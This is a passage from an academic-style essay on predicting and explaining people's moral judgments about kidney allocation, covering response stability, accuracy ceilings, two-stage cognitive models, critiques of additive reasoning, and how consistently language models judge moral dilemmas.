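Even with the right list of features, a model may leave out a combination that matters. In kidney allocation, it might predict most choices well but be badly wrong on choices about, say, young parents who drink. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, developed a way to search for such gaps. They fitted their models to 80 per cent of 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions about which of two groups of pedestrians to spare, and tested the models on the rest.

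Their starting model gave each type of character a value and added a penalty for swerving and another for crossing illegally. They then trained a neural network on the same dilemmas without specifying how the characters should combine. The network did worse than the simple model with small samples but better with millions of answers, so the simple model was missing some predictable pattern in the answers.

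The obvious way to find the gap is to look at the dilemmas where the simple model is furthest from people's answers. But the answers contain noise. If *f* is people's true tendency in a dilemma, *g* is the simple model's prediction and *y* is the observed answer, then on average

(*y* − *g*)² = (*f* − *g*)² + the variance of the noise

With millions of dilemmas, the largest gaps between the simple model's predictions and the raw answers are mostly noise. In the most extreme case, 99.4 per cent of 649 responses were to let the car kill four people to save a dog and three cats. In 44 very similar dilemmas, the share was only 11 to 26 per cent. Chance could not produce this difference with 649 independent answers, so the data for that dilemma are probably faulty. Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the simple model with the network's predictions instead of the raw answers. The network,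 which learns from many similar dilemmas, predicted 17 per cent for the dog-and-cats dilemma.

The comparison revealed a gap between the two models in some dilemmas where the car could stay on course and kill a person crossing illegally, or swerve and kill an animal crossing legally. The simple model added the penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing, and often predicted that people would sacrifice the human. In one case, it predicted that 70 per cent would do so, while the network predicted 27 per cent and the true figure was 30 per cent. The researchers added a rule favouring humans over animals, then similar rules for differences such as age and sex, and then combinations of these. They stopped when the simple model predicted judgments as well as the network.

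| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% |
| Values for the characters only | 71.9% |
| Both (the starting model) | 75.6% |
| Starting model with six added rules | 76.0% |
| Final model, with further rules and combinations | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Overall answers to each dilemma, looked up in a table | 80.4% |

The last figure, 80.4 per cent, is measured on the same answers used to build the table, so it is not a held-out accuracy. If only one person judged a dilemma, for example, the table always predicts that answer correctly. The best possible accuracy for a single model of all visitors is therefore probably below 80.4 per cent, and the final model may be closer to that limit than it is to 80.4 per cent.

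An improvement of 1.2 percentage points in overall accuracy can matter more than its size suggests, because large errors in uncommon cases, such as predicting 70 per cent where the answer is 30, barely change the overall figure. In a program that helps to allocate kidneys, an error like that could affect the same kind of patient every time.

Searching data for patterns also turns up false ones, so Agrawal and colleagues registered predictions based on three of their discoveries and tested them in new experiments. When choosing between a human and a dog, people spared criminals 11 to 28 per cent less often than they spared other humans, and this held in all 18 comparisons. They were more lenient towards children who crossed illegally alone than towards children who did so with an adult, and 10 of the 12 predictions about this held. When there was no crossing signal and the car was heading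 for somebody they were less inclined to save, they treated that person almost as if he or she were crossing illegally, and all eight predictions about this held. About half of the predictions in the last two experiments were of no significant difference, which is weaker evidence because a small experiment can easily miss a real difference.

Someone building a program to give advice could use the same comparison to find and remove a pattern that ought not to count, such as treating criminals as less than human.

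Kidney surveys are much too small to train a network in this way. Even pooled, Freedman and colleagues' 8,092 choices cover only eight patients. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) offers a possible solution, which is to automate the comparison by using an existing model of human cognition to make the predictions and a language model to suggest what the simple model lacks. It tests this procedure on choices between options with several attributes. For kidneys, the cognitive model would first have to predict held-out choices between patients better than the simple model does. Otherwise, differences between the two models' predictions could come from the cognitive model's mistakes.

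## Checking whether people give the same answer twice

Suppose the nurse chooses a 60-year-old abstainer over a 40-year-old who had three drinks a day. She may have a settled view about drinking, or she may have been close to a tie and would choose the other patient a few days later. A single survey records the same answer either way, so researchers have to ask her again on another day. Holding some answers back for testing doesn't reveal the difference, because a mood that lasts through one sitting affects those answers as much as the others.

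People expect moral judgments to last, unlike choices about what to eat, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) point out in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* They asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five, and repeated the questions about a week later. Depending on the dilemma, between 8 and 20 per cent of people switched to the other side of the response scale.

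Researchers who train software on human judgments rarely check whether people give the same answer twice. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie et al., 2023) searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported whether people agreed with their own earlier labels. In its own test, 16 people labelled the same texts twice, two weeks apart, and each person's two labels for a text matched 74 per cent of the time. The test used texts that earlier readers had disagreed about, so people would probably be more consistent on ordinary texts.

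### Two measures of stability

Response stability is the percentage of a person's answers to a repeated conflict that match their more common answer. If the nurse sees one conflict ten times and chooses the same patient eight times, her response stability is 80 per cent. The figure can't fall below 50 per cent. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would average about 62 per cent over ten repeats, because one side usually comes up more often by luck.

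Model stability measures consistency on conflicts that the survey didn't repeat. Researchers fit a separate model to a person's answers from each day and count how often the models make the same prediction. Suppose Monday's answers suggest that the nurse treats each daily drink as offsetting five years of youth, and Thursday's suggest seven. The two models then make opposite predictions about the 40-year-old drinker and the 60-year-old abstainer. If they disagree on two of ten new conflicts, model stability is 80 per cent.

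### Ten sessions in two weeks

Boerstler and colleagues asked people to answer 60 kidney questions in each of ten sessions over two weeks. They analysed responses from the 19 people in their first study and the 52 in their second who answered at least half of the questions. Every session included the same six conflicts, once each in the first study and twice each in the second. The researchers chose three to be easy and three to be contested.

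In the second study, average response stability was about 99 per cent on the easy conflicts and 86 to 88 per cent on the contested ones, but participants varied widely. On each contested conflict, between 15 and 23 participants never changed their answer, while three or four split their answers almost evenly. Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six conflicts.

These repeats can distinguish disagreement between people from inconsistency in one person's answers. In one contested conflict, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years, supported an elderly relative, could work 20 hours a week after the transplant and was underweight. The second would gain 20 years, had waited three years, supported nobody, could work 40 hours a week and was obese. The answers split almost evenly, 52.9 per cent to 47.1, but people gave the answer they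 chose most often 86.4 per cent of the time. If everyone had answered at random, that figure would have been about 59 per cent. Most participants therefore leaned clearly towards one patient, but they disagreed about which.

The models, which are random forests that combine the predictions of many small decision trees, were less stable than people's answers. The table shows how often two models made the same prediction across all possible pairs of patients.

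| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Simulated person with a fixed rule | 88.3% | 88.6% |

The simulated person in the second study always gave the kidney to whoever had waited longer, and used the other features in a fixed order to break ties. Models of this perfectly consistent person still disagreed about 11 per cent of the time, because 60 answers are too few to recover the rule. Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining gap of seven to nine points as evidence that real people change how they decide from one session to the next.

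That conclusion goes further than the comparison allows. A person whose weights never changed but who wavered on close calls would also give different answers on different days, and so produce different models. A fairer baseline would be a simulated person with constant weights and realistic noise. The small gap between the first two rows also probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers. The models in the first row are more precise because each was built from all of a person's sessions, while those in the second row were each built from only one.

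### Haste and close calls

Boerstler and colleagues found no sign that people changed their answers because they were rushing. In the second study, stability was 93.1 per cent over all the repeated questions and 92.1 per cent when they counted only answers that took at least nine seconds. On the contested conflicts, people took longer when they departed from their usual answer (13.7 seconds on average against 9.1, in the evenly split example). Misclicks are also an unlikely cause, because a window asked participants to confirm each choice and they went back less than 2 per cent of the time.

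The evidence better fits the explanation that people change their answers because the choice is close. The researchers estimated each person's weights, added up the points for both patients and compared the gap between the totals with how consistently the person answered. On contested conflicts, people were more consistent when the gap was larger, with a correlation of 0.43. Part of this may be circular because the weights came partly from the repeated answers. If someone wavers on a conflict, the fitted weights will tend to make it look close. A later study, described below, avoided this problem by estimating the weights only from the other questions, and found the same pattern.

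Near-ties reveal the most about the nurse's weights, but they are also the questions she is least likely to answer the same way twice, which makes her judgments harder to model.

Asking a person the same question more than once helps identify her usual answer. If she gives that answer 86 per cent of the time and each response is independent of the others, the majority of three responses will match it about 95 per cent of the time. For someone who is split 55 to 45, asking three times raises the figure only from 55 to about 57 per cent.

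### The limit on accuracy

A short calculation gives the limit that this instability puts on a model's accuracy. Let *p* be the chance that a person gives their usual answer to a conflict, and suppose a program predicts that answer with probability *q* and the other answer the rest of the time. The program is right with probability

*qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)

If *p* is 0.86, this equals 0.14 + 0.72*q*. It is largest when *q* is 1, so the best policy is to predict the usual answer every time, which is right 86 per cent of the time. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) gives the general rule that the lowest possible error is one minus the probability of the most likely answer. Designers of software that recommends films and products met the same limit earlier, as Jasberg and Sizov (2017) discuss in *The Magic Barrier Revisited*.

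The limit depends on whose answers the model predicts. In the evenly split conflict, a single prediction for everybody could be right at most 52.9 per cent of the time, while personal models could reach at most 86.4 per cent on average. Easy questions raise both the limit and the score. This is why Boerstler and colleagues could report an average accuracy of 89 per cent for personal models in their second study, slightly above the limit for the contested conflicts alone.

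The rate at which two of a person's answers match is lower than the limit on how accurately a model can predict them. With *p* at 0.86, two independent answers from the nurse match when both are her usual answer or both are the unusual one, which happens 0.86² + 0.14², or 76 per cent, of the time. A model that always predicts her usual answer is right 86 per cent of the time. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) demonstrated this effect with simulated people in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*.

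Estimating the limit takes many repeats. Someone who answers a question only twice, by tossing a coin, will appear 75 per cent stable on average. In Inoshita's work on emotion labels, each text had only three or four readers, and estimates of the lowest possible error ranged from 26 to 39 per cent depending on the statistical method. The second kidney study repeated each conflict up to 20 times, so its figures are much more reliable, though still slightly too high for people who waver.

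A program could beat the limit if its inputs included whatever made the person switch. If the nurse favours younger patients when she is tired, a program given the time of day could predict her answers better. But predicting tired answers would not help the surgeon woken at 3 a.m. A better test for him would compare the model's prediction with the answer he gives most often over several rested sessions. Instability doesn't limit that score to 86 per cent, and a model trained on many different conflicts can average out some of the noise in each.

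### When the model goes out of date

If people's answers only varied around fixed weights, a model fitted today would be just as accurate next week. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, looked for signs that the weights themselves change. Each patient in their study was described by eight features: child dependants, years of life gained, drinks a day, violent crimes, obesity, expected working hours, years on the waiting list and the chance of rejecting the kidney. They analysed the 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions, typically about two days apart. More than 800 others passed the attention checks but completed fewer sessions, and they may have been less careful.

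Depending on the conflict, between 6 and 20 per cent of answers differed from the person's usual answer. People were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other. Those who relied on more features were less consistent.

For model stability, Keswani and colleagues subtracted the agreement that chance would produce:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

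If two models agree on 80 per cent of cases and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, their agreement corrected for chance is 0.6. This measure fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

The researchers then divided people at the median on both measures. Of these people, 147 were stable in both their answers and their models, 153 were unstable in both, and 104 were stable in only one. The researchers trained two kinds of neural network on each person's own answers and one small language model, GPT-2, on everybody's pooled answers. With one of the personal networks, error was 16 percentage points higher for people unstable in both than for people stable in both. With GPT-2, the gap was only 5 points, but GPT-2 made more errors than the personal networks in every group.

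Some of this difference follows from the limit on accuracy, since unstable answers are harder to predict whatever the cause. The growth in error over time is better evidence of real change. When the researchers trained a network on one session and tested it on later ones, error rose significantly in three out of four tests for people whose answers and models were both unstable. The rise was modest. For models trained on the first session, the fitted trend was no more than about four percentage points by the end of the fifth session. Drifting weights or growing carelessness could produce this rise, but constant noise would not. This group also answered faster than people whose answers were unstable but whose models were stable, so haste may matter for some people after all.

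### Which answer to follow

Suppose the nurse favoured the younger patient on Monday and the older one on Thursday. If she changed her mind after thinking about it, the model should follow Thursday's answer. If she was paying attention on Monday but exhausted on Thursday, it should follow Monday's. If she has no settled view, it should give little weight to either answer.

Perfect consistency is not the goal. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), a study of people learning to recognise techniques of social influence in text, notes that someone who never changed a label could not have improved at the task. Some people interviewed about kidney allocation also revised their views.

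Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of their participants back for a third round to find out how many changes came from reasons. A reasoned change should last, but people who had crossed the scale between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of crossing it again. If reasons were the cause, open-minded people should change more often, but a questionnaire on open-mindedness did not predict who changed. About 16 per cent of participants said that thought or discussion had changed their mind about at least one dilemma, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. None of these tests is decisive, since people can be wrong about why they changed, but together they suggest that most week-to-week reversals did not come from reflection.

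The gradual changes in the kidney study are harder to interpret. People with stable answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, and Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. Tired people may save effort by relying only on the feature they care about most, in which case their earlier answers are better evidence of their views. Or people may work out what they think by making choices and come to hold a simpler view, in which case their later answers are better evidence.

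People who finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them, and the researchers compared these ratings with each feature's importance in the fitted models. The gap was largest among people with the most stable answers, who used few features but said that more mattered. If they still thought at the end that the neglected features mattered, they had probably taken a shortcut rather than changed their mind. But they may also have reported that features influenced them because considering those features seemed responsible. The difference between groups was only borderline significant, and it disappeared when people ranked the features instead of rating them.

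Better-designed surveys could separate fatigue from reflection. Fatigue should build up during a session and fade after a night's sleep, while a change of mind should last, so researchers could compare answers from the end of one session with those from the start of the next. They could also show the nurse her two answers side by side, as Keswani and colleagues suggest for people who weigh many features, and ask which she stands by and why. Her reply might also depend on how the question is worded, but she would give it knowing that her earlier answers were inconsistent.

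She may reply that she can't choose between the patients. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who is indifferent can pick different patients on different days without changing how she decides. A survey that offers a coin flip as an answer would record her indifference directly. The choice still matters to the two patients, so in such a case a program that advises a surgeon should report that she has no settled preference, even if its estimate leans slightly one way.

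## Checking whether the model decides for the reasons people have

A model could predict the nurse's usual answer every time and still misrepresent her reasons for giving it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg hope models will explain judgments as well as predict them. They write that if a model's features correspond to a person's own reasons, the model can show "not only that but why" she makes a judgment. That condition needs testing because, although the features come from the people surveyed, researchers choose the kind of formula that combines them.

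Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022) argue in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making* that a good decision in clinical ethics must be transparent as well as accurate. Patients should hear which values counted and how the hospital weighed them. Doctors can find this hard to explain, because they may know only roughly how much weight they give each value. A program with explicit weights could help. A committee might see how much weight the program gave to a patient's welfare, decide that welfare deserves more in this case, and say why. But if the weights don't match how the committee reasons, patients will get a precise but false explanation.

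### How a wrong explanation can predict well

Suppose the nurse favours patients with dependants over those without, regardless of how many they have, and otherwise chooses whoever would gain more years of life. A model predicts that she chooses the patient with more dependants and considers years of life only when the numbers are equal. If patients have zero, one or two dependants and would gain 10, 20 or 30 years, there are nine profiles and 36 pairs. The nurse's rule decides 33 pairs, and the model's predictions match her choices in 30 of them, or 91 per cent. In the other three, a patient with one dependant would gain more years than a patient with two. The hospital would tell a father of one that he lost out because the other patient had two children, although the nurse thinks the second child should make no difference.

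Even a model that predicts every choice correctly can leave people's reasoning unclear. Suppose a survey describes patients by waiting time and years gained, each with three levels. One person compares waiting time first and uses years gained only to break ties. Another adds three points for each level of waiting time and one for each level of years gained. They choose the same patient in every pair, because a one-level lead in waiting time is worth three points and years gained can offset at most two. They would disagree only about a new patient who stood to gain far more years than anyone in the survey. Until such a case arises, researchers have to ask people how they decide to learn which method each one uses.

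### Twenty people thinking aloud

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* reports online interviews conducted in 2024 with 20 people in the United States, who imagined joining a hospital committee that was writing new rules for allocating kidneys. Each person said which features should count, then reasoned aloud through three choices between patients. The first choice set two features the participant had named against each other. The other two choices were the same for everyone and came from the study by Boerstler and colleagues, in which many people had changed their answers to them. Fourteen participants chose the same patient in the second choice, and 12 did in the third.

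Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or some other rule that did not count each unit of a feature equally. One considered only whether a patient had dependants, not how many, reasoning that the suffering is enormous whether one child loses a parent or two do. Some counted waiting time only once it reached about five years. The interviewers had told all participants that patients survive on dialysis for five to ten years on average, which may partly explain that threshold.

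Eight people made a hard choice based on a single important feature. In the third comparison, one patient had a dependant and would gain 10 years, while the other had none and would gain 20. One participant chose the second patient for the extra years. Another thought the pros and cons cancelled out and chose the first patient because that patient had waited longer.

Four participants awarded points. In the second comparison, one of them counted three advantages for one patient (dependants, years of life and normal weight) and two for the other (working hours and waiting time). That participant also said that dependants and years of life should weigh more, so this was not a plain count either.

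The interviewers also described five ways of deciding and asked participants how well each matched their own. Most said the closest match was giving each feature a weight and adding or comparing the weights. These self-descriptions support a simple weighted sum better than the participants' reasoning aloud does. But these participants could say only which features weighed more, not by how much, and many confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend.

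People also gave different reasons for counting the same feature. Some used past drinking to predict whether a patient would look after the new kidney, while others wanted to hold patients responsible for what they had done. Both reasons give drinking a negative weight, but ten years of sobriety would greatly weaken the first and might not weaken the second at all. Similarly, some people counted waiting time because they took it as a sign of urgency, others because it meant years of suffering on dialysis, and others because they wanted patients to get a fair turn. Even when a model predicts well, its weight for a feature can't show which of these reasons people had.

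Four participants changed their minds as they talked. One said that working hours should not matter, but then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life after the transplant. Six were unsure, and some thought more information could change their judgments. One chose a patient in the third comparison but said they "wouldn't sleep well after making this decision".

Thirteen of the 20 thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human oversight. One liked the idea of a computer doing the "cold math" because it would spare people guilt. Another was most frightened by the loss of empathy. A third worried that AI systems "don't think like a human" and might rank priorities differently. More accurate predictions would not fully resolve this third worry, because it is also about how the systems reason.

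The interviews suggest how people decide, but they are weaker evidence of how often people decide that way. Each participant made only three choices, two of which were picked because they were hard, and the reasons people give aloud may not be their actual reasons. Some remarks are also more consistent with a weighted sum than they seem. One participant put more weight on waiting time in the third comparison because the patients were closer on other features. In a weighted sum, waiting time would decide such a case even if its weight stayed the same, because the other features would nearly cancel out.

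### Editing the features, then combining them

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model that can learn thresholds and similar shortcuts from a person's choices. It has two stages:

1. An editing rule turns each feature of a patient into a score. The rule may ignore the feature, apply a threshold, give less credit for each additional year, or leave the value as it is.
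2. A fixed rule combines the scores. In the main version, the model adds up each patient's scores and turns the difference between the totals into a probability, as the Bradley–Terry model does.

If *h*₁ is the editing rule for the first feature, *h*₂ the rule for the second, and so on, then

P(A over B) = σ([*h*₁(A₁) + *h*₂(A₂) + …] − [*h*₁(B₁) + *h*₂(B₂) + …])

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns a difference of zero into a 50 per cent chance. Ordinary logistic regression is the special case in which every editing rule multiplies its feature by a fixed weight. The editing rule for one feature can also depend on another feature of the same patient, called a context feature.

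Cousins and colleagues derive this structure from five axioms about how choices should behave.

| Axiom | In plain words | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Complementarity | Showing the two patients in the other order does not change either one's chance | Very little alone, since almost any rule can satisfy it |
| Weak transitivity | The chances for A against B and for B against C determine the chance for A against C | Separate comparisons have to fit together |
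| Codomain span | For any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, there is a possible rival who gives exactly that probability | With the first two axioms, a single score for each patient |
| Noninteractive compositionality | The effect of changing two features follows from the effect of changing each one alone | The patient's score is a sum of edited features |
| Conditionally interactive compositionality | The same holds, except that context features can change how the others count | Editing rules can differ between contexts |

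The last two axioms are alternatives, and Cousins and colleagues do not expect either to hold for everyone. They describe all five as weaker than the assumptions of classical choice theory, which require choices to come from a single underlying score. But their theorem shows that the first three together imply such a score, so anyone who satisfies them and usually prefers A to B and B to C must also usually prefer A to C. Codomain span can't literally be true of a survey with 81 possible patients, because a patient can have at most 81 different chances of being chosen, one against each possible patient.

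The paper acknowledges that people sometimes break these rules. This raises the question of whether a model that never breaks them matches the process people use or an idealised version of it. A surgeon who wants advice may prefer the idealised version, but it is a less faithful explanation of what he did.

### Recovering a rule that is already known

To test whether the model finds the right rule, Cousins and colleagues simulated five decision-makers whose rules they knew. One gives a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, a point to each patient with any dependants and a point to each patient who has waited more than six years. The simulation then adds random noise, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, to the difference in points and chooses the patient who comes out ahead.

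Suppose Patient A would gain 20 years, has no dependants and has waited eight years. Patient B would gain 10 years, has two dependants and has waited three years. A gets two points and B gets one, so the simulated decision-maker chooses A about 84 per cent of the time. If B had waited seven years, the points would be equal and each patient would have an even chance, but another five years of waiting would not help B further.

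The two-stage model learned editing rules from 1,000 choices. Its rule for dependants jumps between zero and one, and its rule for waiting time jumps after six years. Logistic regression showed that both features mattered, but it fitted a straight line to each, which hid the jumps. The models differed much less in their accuracy on unseen choices, which was 76 per cent for the two-stage model, 74 per cent for logistic regression and 68 per cent for a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions.

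The point for gaining more years is harder to recover, because it goes to whichever patient would gain more, no matter by how much. If patients can gain 10, 20 or 30 years, the step from 10 to 20 would have to be worth one point, the step from 20 to 30 one point, and both steps together also one point. No editing rule can meet all three conditions. This may also be why the model beat the simpler methods on four simulated decision-makers but not on a fifth, who counts how many features favour each patient. Yet some of the people interviewed described deciding in roughly this way.

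### Better explanations, similar accuracy

For real choices, Cousins and colleagues used the answers of 15 people from the first study by Boerstler and colleagues and 40 from the second. After they left out the repeated questions, an average of about 383 answers per person remained in the first study and 330 in the second. They fitted each model to a random 70 per cent of one person's answers and tested it on the other 30 per cent, repeating this 20 times.

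| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model, main version | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Small neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Additive model with smooth curves | 87% | 84% | 88% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The two-stage model predicted real people's judgments as accurately as logistic regression in one study and one percentage point more accurately in the other, so the main argument for using it is its explanations. Its lead was larger on simulated people, but the researchers had built them from the kinds of shortcut that the model was designed to find. The gap on real people may also be small because many pairs contained no conflict, and any sensible model will get most of those right.

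According to the two-stage model, for example, dependants and drinking mattered most to a survey participant labelled P4, and past crimes hardly mattered. Having one dependant instead of none made a big difference, but a second made little. Years of life gained counted only for patients without dependants. Logistic regression found the ranking of features but neither the threshold nor the interaction. It predicted 76 per cent of P4's choices, compared with 78 per cent for the two-stage model, a gap too small to show which account is right.

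Researchers could tell the two accounts apart by asking P4 to choose between two patients who each have one dependant and differ only in that one would gain 30 years and the other 10. If the two-stage model is right, P4 should be close to indifferent, whereas a positive weight for years gained implies a preference for the patient who would gain 30. Researchers could also show P4 both descriptions and ask which is more familiar. Cousins and colleagues say user studies are still needed to test how well people understand and trust these models.

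The model also requires each feature to always affect the decision in the same direction. This probably helps when there are few answers, but it excludes some reasonable views. The second study included both underweight and obese patients, and a person who prefers patients of normal weight to both would violate this requirement.

### When reasons do not add up

Editing the features doesn't change the last step, in which the model adds them up. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg doubt such simple sums and expect moral considerations to interact in complex ways, as particularists have long argued.

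Particularism is the view that morality does not depend on general principles. Its best-known argument starts from holism, the claim that a fact can be a reason for an act in one case and no reason, or even a reason against it, in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a remark's being funny, which is sometimes a reason to make it and sometimes a reason to keep quiet. Ross thought that gratitude always counts in favour of an act, but Dancy denies that such considerations must always count the same way. Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, describes particularists as claiming that no finite statement can capture when a feature becomes a reason.

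One test is whether the model can treat a patient's children differently depending on whether the patient has been convicted of child abuse. Suppose the nurse must choose between a patient with five children and a patient with none. If neither has a criminal record, she chooses the parent. If both have convictions for child abuse, she no longer counts the children in the parent's favour. A plain weighted sum has to give the parent the same chance in both cases, because the difference between the patients is the same. The two-stage model can represent her view by making the conviction a context feature. The score then rises with the number of children for patients without a conviction and stays flat for the others. For this to work, the survey must distinguish child abuse from other crimes and include enough questions about it.

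Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest that a short wait might also count less against a patient whose need is as urgent as that of people diagnosed earlier. The version that Cousins and colleagues tested allows only one context feature per person, so it could not represent both this exception and the one about child abuse. Their theory allows more context features, but each one adds numbers to estimate. With four features of three values each, a weighted sum has four numbers to estimate, and separate editing rules have eight. One context feature raises this to 20, two to 44 and three to 80. With 80 numbers, the model can give each of the 81 possible patients their own score, so it no longer explains anything.

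Holism alone therefore does not rule out the method, because a program can still learn a rule with a stated exception. The method runs into difficulty if the exceptions never end, or if each one is too rare for a survey to reveal.

Some apparent interactions may come from choosing the wrong features. Keeling's *A dilemma for reasons additivity* discusses a runner who minds heat or rain alone but not both together, because rain makes the heat easier to bear. Suppose each factor counts as 1 if present and −1 if absent, with weights *w*₁ for heat and *w*₂ for rain, and the runner should go only if the weighted sum is not negative. Staying in when it is only hot requires *w*₁ − *w*₂ < 0, and staying in when it is only raining requires *w*₂ − *w*₁ < 0. Adding these gives 0 < 0, so no weights work. A defender of addition can reply that the real reason is discomfort, and that heat and rain matter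 only because they cause it. Similarly, the nurse may care how much the children would lose if their parent died, which could be little or nothing if the parent abused them. That feature might simply add to the others, but somebody would have to estimate it for every patient.

Keeling also argues that adding up factors can represent cases in which either of two factors is enough, or cases in which both are necessary, but not both kinds. This objection has less force against the kidney models because it assumes that the sum is compared with a fixed threshold of zero. In the kidney models, a patient only needs a higher total than the other patient, so the number of advantages needed may depend on how high the other patient's total is.

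Interactions can also undermine tests that change one feature and hold everything else constant. *The Significance of Value Additivity* gives the example of a football team of mediocre players who beat a team of brilliant individualists because they coordinate well. Testing players one at a time would miss that coordination. Likewise, the nurse's choice between two patients who differ only in dependants and waiting time shows how she trades off those features for that kind of patient, but she might do so differently if both were close to death.

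The two-stage model has the most trouble with interactions between the two patients. *Essentially Comparative Concepts* (Dancy, 2005) discusses Larry Temkin's idea that the factors relevant to comparing two options may depend on which options they are. Several people in the interviews said that they ignored small differences. One dismissed a two-year gap in waiting time and decided by years of life instead. If this person always ignores a gap of two years but not four, they will treat waits of one and three years as equal, and waits of three and five years as equal, but favor a patient who has waited five years over one who has waited one. Editing rules can't produce this pattern, because they give each waiting time the same score whoever the other patient is. The remark doesn't prove that the person reasons this way, since years of life may have outweighed a small advantage in waiting time.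 Three questions about patients who differ only in waiting time, with a coin flip allowed as an answer, would help to settle this.

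## Using a language model to predict the judgments

The models described so far reduce each patient to a few numbers. A large language model can read the nurse's own description of the case, so it could use the fact that patient A stopped drinking two years ago to look after his children, even if nobody had listed that as a feature. It needs no special formula for thresholds or exceptions, and it can predict judgments before anyone has run a survey.

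To get a prediction from a language model, a builder can ask which patient people in general, or a particular nurse, would choose to receive a kidney. Asking which patient should receive it produces the model's own verdict instead. The builder can also train the model further on survey answers so that it learns to reproduce them.

### The model's own verdict

*Who Gets the Kidney?* tested nine language models, all since replaced by newer ones, on questions from earlier human surveys. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. When two patients differed only in age or drinking, the models generally chose the same patient as most people. They matched people's choices less well when the patients differed in their number of dependants, and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the patient with fewer.

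The models also judged the eight patients from Freedman and colleagues' survey. Five of the nine models put drinking ahead of age, whereas people put age first. In every pair that differed in age, most people chose the younger patient. The two DeepSeek models nearly always did the same, though the researchers count this as another departure from human priorities. The DeepSeek models' choices did not reflect how closely people split between the healthiest 70-year-old and the 30-year-old heavy drinker who had had cancer.

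The models' answers also varied much less than people's. On 14 basic questions, 17.3 per cent of people's answers went against the majority. When the researchers asked each model the same questions 60 times, its less common answers made up between 0.2 and 6.2 per cent of the total. Consistency is a good quality in an adviser, but asking one model 60 times is not the same as asking 60 people, and anyone who took the answers as a picture of public opinion would underestimate how much people disagree.

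On the contested conflicts from Boerstler and colleagues, most models often chose the minority's answer. They gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and working hours, and less to waiting time and obesity. People were almost evenly split on some of these conflicts, so choosing the minority's answer is not a serious error in itself. But a hospital that consulted such a model would get only one answer and would not learn that people disagree.

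These models also probably lack settled priorities. Describing patient B before patient A changed which patient Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred in five of the 14 basic questions, though it never changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking first when shown the earlier questions and answers, but put age first without them.

Some newer models have the same weakness. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 and three other models pairs of moral violations, such as physical harm and disloyalty, and asked which was worse. They used six sets of examples, from more to less severe, and presented every pair in both orders. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order changed how a model ranked the violations or whether its choices formed a ranking at all. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, giving the same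 result in both orders for three of the six sets.

Averaging over all sets and orders hid the problem, because it gave four of the five models a tidy ranking with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. Wasson and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and measured the probability of the first word of the answer, so models that reason before answering may be more consistent.

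Comparisons based on the Moral Machine's driving dilemmas rely on similar averages. Kazuhiro Takemoto published an early one in 2024. The latest, by Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, covers 75 model configurations, nearly all released in 2024 or 2025, with DeepSeek V3.2 among the newest. Each judged 5,000 or 10,000 dilemmas. Takemoto calculated how strongly each of the nine factors, such as age or legality, affected a model's choices, and then measured the distance, *D*, between those nine numbers and the human averages. The distance shrank as model size, *S*, grew:

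*D* ∝ *S*^−0.10

A model ten times as large is about 21 per cent closer to the human averages, and a model must be about 1,000 times as large to halve the distance. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer, especially the smaller ones.

A smaller distance from the human averages is not always better, because those averages come from forced choices. A language model that ignored sex and status would be further from the averages but closer to what people told Bigman and Gray they wanted.

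In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT matched the majority verdict of human annotators 88 to 89 per cent of the time but often selected different moral grounds for it. On questions about duties, the overlap between the principles people and models selected was only 0.235 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models agreed with one another about the grounds more than they agreed with people, so asking a second model is a poor substitute for asking a person.

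### Asking what people would say

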